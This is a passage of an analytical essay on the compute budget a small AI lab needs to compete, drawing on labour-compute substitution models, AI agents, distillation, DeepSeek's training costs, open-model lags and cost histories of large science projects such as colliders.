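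Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, γ = 0.5 and fixed compute, Davidson calculates that unlimited labour would speed up AI software progress at most sixfold. Other economic estimates give ceilings of about 2 to 100 times. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because abundant researchers could shrink experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimise every part of the software. His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1 (ρ between −0.2 and 0), which gives a ceiling of at least 32 times.

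He also doubts that factory data is a good guide to AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and bottlenecks weaken. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one.

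His argument about experiments matters most for a lab's budget. He argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability.

A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let a lab run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, an efficiency gain raises effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so their ratio E, which represents the number of these experiments a lab can run, doesn't change.

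Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a strict bottleneck on algorithmic progress. First, labs may learn to extrapolate from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale. Second, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

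The historical record is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it fits equally well with researchers having become better at extrapolation, and they may not keep improving at the same rate. Gains that grow with scale, like the Transformer's, are also hard to measure in small models. Davidson himself gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite compute limits.

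### What carries over to two competing labs

Much of Davidson's argument concerns the field as a whole and doesn't show that a small lab can make up for having less compute than a large one. When algorithms become more efficient, both labs can run more experiments, so a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold unless the small lab keeps the improvement to itself. The large lab also sets the size of a frontier training run, and therefore how big an experiment must be to count as near-frontier for either lab.

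The amounts of labour also differ. An intelligence explosion might multiply research labour by thousands or millions, while a lab recruiting people can perhaps outnumber a rival by two or three to one. The table applies several models to a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute. The Cobb–Douglas model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives R&D compute a weight of 0.45 and labour a weight of 0.55, while the version in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. The other rows assume γ = 0.5.

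| Model | Research with equal staff | Staff needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute (σ = 2.58) | 46% | 2.5 times |
| Redwood Research (σ = 1) | 35% | 6.6 times |
| Davidson, upper end (σ = 1) | 32% | 10 times |
| Davidson, lower end (σ = 0.83) | 28% | 81 times |
| Two-thirds weight on compute (σ = 1) | 22% | 100 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (σ ≈ 0) | 10% | impossible |

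In all the models, the small lab does between a tenth and a half as much research as its rival when both have equal staff. The models differ far more on how many people would close the gap, and only the first gives a number a lab could realistically hire. Even if Davidson is right about an intelligence explosion, a small lab could not hire enough people to make up for a tenfold compute deficit.

Better researchers may help more than additional ones. Someone who chooses experiments well learns more from each chip, which has the same effect as having more chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this skill research taste. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland estimates that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.

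If a fourfold advantage in taste worked like four times the compute, it would raise the small lab in the example with σ = 0.5 from 18% of its rival's research to 57%. Hiring unlimited ordinary researchers would raise it only to 20%. Talent can therefore offset a lack of compute even when the two are complements, if it reduces the number of experiments each discovery takes.

However, a small lab is unlikely to have a fourfold advantage, because Lifland's figure compares the best researchers with the median, and large labs employ some of the best too. The small lab's advantage depends on how much better its researchers' choices are than those of the people who direct its rival's research. It lasts only as long as the small lab keeps those researchers.

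### Compute per researcher

A small lab may have less compute than its rivals but more per researcher. Compute per researcher is R&D compute, measured in dollars, chips or FLOP, divided by the number of research staff. It is a good guide to how long a researcher will wait for chips and how large an experiment they can run without asking colleagues to give up chips.

Compute per researcher is a poor guide to what the whole lab can do. Suppose a lab with 50 researchers spends $500 million a year on R&D compute, or $10 million each, and a rival with 2,000 researchers spends $15 billion, or $7.5 million each. The small lab has a third more compute per researcher. But in a Cobb–Douglas model with equal weights, it does only about 3% as much research, because it has a thirtieth of the compute and a fortieth of the staff. Even if heavy duplication at the larger lab made λ 0.5, the small lab would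 progress only 17% as fast.

The small lab can also run fewer large experiments, even if its researchers pool their shares of compute. A run at 10% of frontier scale costs about $112 million, so the lab's whole budget would pay for four such runs, while its rival could pay for more than 130.

Compute per researcher depends on who counts as a researcher. Whitfill and Wu had to use total headcount, which includes operations and product staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts everyone in the company's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Two labs' figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. An average can also hide the fact that one team holds most of the chips, and a lab can raise its figure by losing staff.

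### When compute also buys researchers

All these calculations treat labour as something a lab obtains by hiring. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with some independence, make part of it something a lab obtains with compute. Whitfill and Wu write a lab's research labour as:

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

H is human labour, K_inf is the inference compute running AI researchers, and c is the compute each one needs. Better algorithms (a higher A) let the same chips run more AI researchers. The equation assumes that an AI can fully replace a human researcher. If human labour became negligible, both inputs to research would come from compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute, equally good models and the same split between experiments and agents would then do a tenth of the research, whatever the value of σ, because it would have almost no human labour to substitute for compute.

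Labs are partway to that point. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, a small lab with the same human staff as a larger one but a tenth of its chips and agents would do 19% as much research with σ = 2, compared with 43% if neither lab had agents. If an agent's workday were worth a tenth of a person's, the small lab would do 36% as much.

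The lower value may be more accurate for now. In OpenAI's data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning, the work that research taste improves most.

Anthropic measures the share of work instead of running time. In September 2026, it estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would be 1.35 times as productive. By Redwood Research's formula, software progress would then be about 1.18 times as fast with compute fixed. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with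 work it doesn't lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure. It estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these numbers.

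More compute could explain part of what METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Using the Redwood formula, he concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If AI labour and compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. A small lab that adopted the same agents without adding chips would get only this smaller share of the acceleration.

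Forecasters disagree about how much labour alone can achieve. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic has suggested that the gain needed is roughly ten times what it observes, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times. The higher the true figure, the less help AI agents can be to a lab that is short of compute for experiments.

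Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as staff used agents more, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't settle whether agents can make up for less compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, new security rules cut the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of work waiting for chips.

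### What agents cost a small lab

A well-funded small lab can currently afford as much agent labour per person as OpenAI uses. OpenAI's median researcher by use consumed more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that is $150,000 a year, or $15 million for a lab with 100 researchers, which is small compared with the cost of experiments. Matching OpenAI's 90th percentile, $7,000 a day, would cost that lab $175 million, a large part of a $500 million budget.

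These costs could rise quickly, because OpenAI researchers' use of agents has been doubling fast. A lab that budgeted for June's median, about $150 a day on Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, would have used up its annual allowance in a few months if it spent at August's median.

OpenAI also pays less for the same work, because it covers only the cost of running its models. If its margin were between 70% and 85%, the range of recent estimates for Anthropic, inference that sells for $600 would cost it $90 to $180. A small lab can avoid the mark-up by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but the model would be weaker and would take up chips that could run experiments.

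A weaker model may set a lab back more than the difference in spending suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, while greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks. Extra copies of an agent soon stop helping, because the tasks it can't do hold up the rest. A lab with more copies of a weaker agent could therefore fall behind one with fewer copies of a better agent. The paper deliberately leaves out limits on experiment compute, so it is likely to overstate what agents can achieve for a lab with few chips.

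Frontier labs get the best agents first. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise in OpenAI's use from late July came when its staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Mink argues in the newsletter The Rundown AI that early access gives frontier labs time to adapt how they work to a new model, and that large inference budgets let them use it at scale. The advantage from each model is temporary, but it recurs with every new one.

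A lab that automates more of its research will have to divide its chips between running experiments and running AI agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which can become the bottleneck. In Redwood Research's formula, a fully automated lab would do best with 45% of its R&D compute on experiments and 55% on agents. A lab that now uses nearly all its R&D compute for experiments could therefore end up running fewer of them on the same chips.

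### Compute in forecasting models

Forecasting models combine these relationships to predict what AI will be able to do and when. Most use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling the efficiency of the software counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, is a model of the whole economy. In the model, investors decide how much to spend on chips and on research into better hardware and software. The effective compute used in training determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can perform, and inference compute determines how much AI labour is available to perform them. The extra output then pays for more investment. GATE doesn't include competing labs, so it can help estimate how fast total compute might grow but not which company will keep up.

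The AI Futures Project's model comes closer to describing a single lab. It forecasts when the leading AI company will reach milestones such as an AI that codes so well that the company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Effective compute depends on trends in compute and human labour, and AI contributes more labour as it becomes more capable. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a simulation of the leading AI model's training run, which lets them estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the compute available for AI development.

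They also publish a simpler forecast that leaves out compute. Kokotajlo's version started with AI making programmers twice as fast, assumed that the gain (the speedup minus 1) would double every five months, and set the milestone at a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the milestone around May 2028. The method is transparent, but it assumes compute will keep growing fast enough to sustain the trend, so nobody can use it to compare a rich lab with a poor one.

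In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to test the full model. They calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. In the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. They reported later dates when matching a second estimate, of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

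An analyst can adapt this kind of model to a smaller lab by changing the amount of compute it assumes. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally efficient software would be a year behind. If it also had a tenth of the experiment compute, its software would improve more slowly. Suppose the leader triples its software efficiency each year and the small lab improves at 35% of that pace, as in the Redwood row of the table. The small lab's efficiency would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so it would fall behind by another factor of two each year unless it could copy the leader's improvements.

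## How far copying lowers the budget a lab needs

A lab with little compute can build on other labs' work by reading papers, hiring people from richer labs, reconstructing a rival's methods, starting from an open model, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these shortcuts can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Its test is whether a shortcut helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one, because one that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

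The test matters for a lab that wants to lead or stay close behind the leaders, while one that only wants to show that an idea works can use any saving.

### Papers, staff and proof that something is possible

Published research spares a lab the failed experiments behind each result, but rich labs read the same papers. A poor lab that publishes also gives its inventions to richer labs. DeepSeek, for example, has published a design that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute (GRPO). Publication therefore favours labs that learn more from others' papers than they disclose in their own, whatever their budgets.

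Others can sometimes reconstruct details that the leader keeps secret. A small academic team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but built a similar program within seven months. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team's program used about half as much training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

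Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that never appears in papers, including which ideas failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French lab Mistral, but others move to labs that pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A rich lab can probably hire a poor lab's experts more easily than the reverse, so it's unclear whether staff moves lower the budget a poorer lab needs to compete.

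Just knowing that something is possible helps followers, because the leader had to take the risk without that knowledge. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. But rich followers benefit too. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

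Economists have measured such spillovers in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase, which is far outside the data, the firm's value would rise to only 1.6 to 2 times its original level. Market value is a poor measure of research output, so this only hints that spillovers are too small to close a tenfold gap.

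Copying also takes time and experiments. A lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai had plenty to copy, but they spent most of their R&D compute on things other than final training runs.

### Starting from an open model

An open-weight model lets a lab skip much of the initial training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $13 million, and Moonshot also had to pay for the experiments behind the model. A lab that downloads it avoids both costs. A frontier lab gains much less because it already has a better model.

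Models with openly released weights are only a starting point. Developers often release the weights without the training data, which makes it hard to change the model's basic design and retrain it. Every other lab with a small budget can also download the same model.

A lab that releases an open model still needs chips to serve its customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

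### What distillation saves

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

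DeepSeek ran a larger test with its own reasoning model, R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens. The table gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size here means the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
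| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so the apparent saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH.

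One pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 7.7×10^20 FLOP, or $1,700 at the same prices. But Alibaba had already pretrained the student. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for the 72-billion-parameter version, the pretraining took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the 4×10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for R1. In this case distillation replaced most of the work of teaching a model to reason, but it didn't replace any of the pretraining.

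Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is better evidence of a broad saving. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

OpenAI's small models also suggest a several-fold saving. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

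Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. That seems about right for broad ability, but a lab that cares about one narrow skill could save much more.

The price of a teacher model's outputs is not a major obstacle to copying it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. Even at that rate, 100 billion tokens would cost about $2 million.

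Access is a bigger problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and they can block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, so it evidently can't replace those chips by copying.

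A student model also usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason across many kinds of task, and the lab has to build those tasks and pay for the model's attempts at them.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek is the best example for the view that a small budget can be enough. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered pretraining, an extension to handle longer texts, and a short post-training phase. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000.

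The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. To do that in the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining, the chips would have to average about 35% of their 16-bit peak. This is high but achievable, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit.

DeepSeek stated that its training cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also left out staff, and it priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the final run. If that run took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending, the range for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, total R&D compute spending for V3 would be roughly $24 million to $56 million.

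DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so nobody outside the company knows its total spending. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Those chips also served other models and customers, so the estimate doesn't contradict the cost of V3, but it is a much better guide to what DeepSeek needed before it could train V3 so cheaply.

Even with those costs included, DeepSeek got strong results from relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1, though it calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Its later data put DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at 4.2×10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 at a speculative 6.6×10^25, about 16 times as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, V3.2 scored 146 and GPT-5 scored 150, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.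 Grok 4 scored 147 with more than 100 times V3.2's compute.

A defender of small budgets can also argue that scarcity makes labs inventive. A lab that can't afford a bigger run has to find a better method, while a rich lab may avoid risky changes because a failed run would cost it much more. In a recent example, Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

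These comparisons show that a poor lab can train a good model cheaply once other labs have built comparable ones. OpenAI had released o1 four months before R1, and its o3 model had scored slightly higher than V3.2 more than seven months before V3.2 came out. The comparisons are also between final training runs, so they are little help in estimating the cost of finding the methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many developers. Some were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others when training smaller models, but at the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance.

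DeepSeek, the lab most famous for cheap training, raised about $23 billion in five months. It raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, its first outside funding, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts a second round, in October, at nearly $16 billion. The money is reportedly for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the central priority. These sums don't show how much DeepSeek has spent, but they suggest that clever methods haven't freed it from needing compute.

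### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

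The measured gap depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access on October 23. Willison reports that on a different index it launched ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. Within three weeks, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which by December was well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index.

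The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 there, between the scores of the best closed models from March and April, while the leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a range of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

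*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't obtain. Some of followers' apparent catching up therefore probably comes from training for the public tests.

These lags provide a rough check on Epoch AI's guess about distillation. If the leader's effective compute again grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally efficient software would be 12 months behind. If the actual lag is shorter, the follower must be getting more out of each unit of compute than the leader does.

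| Measure | Lag | Gap in effective compute | Follower's efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's index | 3 months | 1.8× | 5.6× |
| Epoch AI's general index, early 2026 | 4 months | 2.2× | 4.6× |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6.5 months | 3.5× | 2.9× |
| Private benchmarks | 9 months | 5.6× | 1.8× |

An advantage of roughly two to six times fits the view that copying narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. This is only a consistency check, because the growth rate is an assumption and Moonshot's and Z.ai's exact compute is unknown. If their compute gap is smaller than tenfold, copying has helped less than the table suggests. Some of the advantage may also come from the labs' own inventions.

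### Why following closely is different from leading

The lag between public releases may understate the true lag because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Followers also hold models back, so the true lag is longer than the measured one only if leaders wait longer than followers before release.

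A model that matches another's benchmark scores may still be less useful. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own set of benchmarks. They point out that developers can raise public scores by building practice tasks that closely resemble the tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may gain a further advantage by training directly on user feedback, which a lab copying them can't download.

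Cloutier and colleagues divide the development of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, which began the reasoning era. In the agent era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Followers are catching up faster, but a closed frontier lab started every era, and the leaders kept improving while others worked to match their earlier models.

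Copying also gets less useful as the gap closes. A lab that drew level would have no stronger model to distil and no rival's success to show which approach works. To move ahead, it would have to pay for its own exploration and large confirming runs, and its tenfold disadvantage would then apply in full. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that relying too much on their own method could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

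Catching up can still be a sensible first step, because a lab that has spent little on reaching the frontier has more left to spend on passing it. To pass it, the lab needs an idea the leaders don't have and enough compute to show that it works before they find it too.

### When a lab uses a different method

Most of these savings apply only when the follower wants to build roughly what the leader has built. A lab with a different method can't look up which settings work or hire people who have already made the mistakes, and no rival has shown that its method succeeds. Distillation can transfer a language model's answers, but not a learning method that that model's developers never used.

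Some things still carry over, such as software for running large clusters, training data, and ways of finding faults in a run. If the new method starts from an ordinary language model, the lab can download one. The saving then depends on how much of the work is new:

Cost with copying ÷ cost without = n + (1 − n) ÷ s

A lab that copies existing work pays n + (1 − n)/s of the full cost of its programme, where n is the share of that cost that goes to new work and s is the factor by which copying cuts the cost of the rest. If copying makes familiar work five times cheaper, a lab whose programme is 10% new would pay 28% of the full cost, and one whose programme is half new would pay 60%. At 90% new, a lab would pay 92%, so copying would hardly change the budget it needs.

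The new part may also be the most expensive to test, particularly if its benefits appear only at large scale. If the lab reveals that the method works, richer labs benefit from knowing that, as followers did after o1.

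## What large science projects show about minimum budgets

A lab with a new method has no rival's spending to compare against, so people estimating the cost often look to other sciences. The usual comparisons are colliders, genome sequencing, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. They support different views of small budgets because money served a different purpose in each.

### Forecasting from a comparison class

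Planners usually forecast a project's cost by adding up the costs of its parts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view, and argued that it leads to optimism because it ignores how similar projects turned out. The outside view starts from those outcomes. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 studies of this method. The UK government requires it for estimating the cost of new transport projects.

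Collins, in *The outside view*, describes a version by Lovallo and Kahneman (2003). A forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, records their outcomes, and judges where the new project belongs among them. The forecaster then moves that judgement towards the class average:

Forecast = class average + r × (judgement − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such judgements and actual outcomes, from 0 for useless judgements to 1 for perfect ones. Information technology projects have cost 73% more than planned on average. If a manager expects an overrun of 10% and r is 0.3, the forecast overrun is 73 + 0.3 × (10 − 73), or about 54%. A project budgeted at $500 million would therefore be forecast to cost about $770 million.

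The 73% comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher whose team has collected the largest records of cost overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average overruns of 40% for rail projects, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. Across 25 types of project, the averages ran from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner attribute much of this range to modularity. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and get better at it, while a nuclear waste store is close to a one-off.

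Critics led by Peter Love dispute Flyvbjerg's explanation that planners are biased and instead blame complexity and honest error. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank offers a more practical objection. Forecasting from past dams would have stopped good projects as well as some bad ones, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better. An investor who judged every small lab by the average small lab would likewise miss the exceptional ones, which produce the returns.

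The result can also depend heavily on the choice of class. A broad class contains many projects that differ from the new one, and a narrow class contains too few to give a reliable average. For example, Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) treated AI that matches humans in all areas as one of many ambitious research goals, and put the chance of reaching it by 2036 at about 8%. Forecasters who use direct evidence about AI now expect it much sooner.

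### Six projects and what they cost

Large science projects are a narrow class. The costs below come mostly from official accounts. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* and an older CERN page cover the European collider. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, covers its American rival. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* gives the public genome project's cost. The figure for Celera, its private competitor, comes from *The Common Thread* (2002) by Sulston, a leader of the public project. The last two rows follow Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service.

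| Project | Cost | Prices of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 6.5 billion Swiss francs to CERN | not stated | Found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) | about $2 billion spent, over $11 billion forecast | early 1990s | Cancelled in 1993 |
| Human Genome Project | $2.7 billion | 1991 | Complete in 2003 |
| Celera | $300 million or more committed | 1998 | Draft genome in 2001, using public data |
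| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 2008 | First bomb test in July 1945 |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 2008 | Moon landing in July 1969 |

The six famous projects help show how a budget limits research, but we can't estimate a success rate from them. People remember Celera because it nearly beat a far larger programme, and nobody has counted the small challengers that failed.

### Colliders and the unknown threshold

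A collider smashes particles together so that physicists can look for new ones. A heavy particle appears only if the collisions have enough energy, and a rare one only if there are enough collisions. A collider with too little energy or too few collisions can run for years without a discovery.

The designers of the Superconducting Super Collider wanted to find the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives particles their mass, but nobody knew how heavy it was. To be safe, they chose an energy of 40 teraelectronvolts (TeV), which required a ring 87 kilometres around. In 1989, after learning that reducing design risks would cost roughly $2 billion more, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky proposed cutting the energy to 35 TeV. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) recounts that nearly everyone else insisted on 40.

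According to LegiStorm's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), a summary of congressional testimony, the SSC's estimated cost was $5.3 billion in 1987. It rose to $8.25 billion in 1991 and $11.5 billion in 1993. Part of the increase came from Congress's limits on annual funding, which GAO expected to delay construction and add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. APS's *October 1993* reports that workers had dug about 30 kilometres of tunnel by the time Congress cancelled the project. The SSC had spent $2 billion without producing any collisions.

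The LHC found the Higgs boson while running at about half its design energy of 14 TeV, or less than a fifth of the energy planned for the SSC. The discovery did require a minimum energy, but the American physicists had allowed for one several times higher than it turned out to be, and the extra margin helped make their project too expensive to survive. Riordan thinks a 20 TeV machine would probably have escaped cancellation and found the particle. He says the same of a 4–5 TeV collider that Fermilab, the main US accelerator laboratory, proposed in 1983, when planners put its cost at about $600 million. Both judgements rely on hindsight, and the one about the smaller machine is less certain.

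The threshold for discovering the Higgs boson wasn't perfectly sharp. Fermilab's Tevatron collider ran at about 2 TeV until 2011. In July 2012 its two experiments reported signs of the Higgs at about three standard deviations, short of the five that physicists require to claim a discovery. An instrument that is slightly too small may produce a hint that only a larger one can confirm.

CERN also spent less because it put the LHC in a 27-kilometre tunnel built for an earlier collider and fed it with existing accelerators. The SSC's managers had to build a laboratory from nothing in Texas and recruit its staff, which Riordan and his co-authors estimate would have added about $2 billion to the project's cost. Even with CERN's existing infrastructure, the LHC's estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, an overrun of over 50%. Those figures exclude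 staff costs, which were another 2.2 billion in CERN's accounts, and most of the 1.5 billion spent on detectors.

### What Celera saved, and what it took

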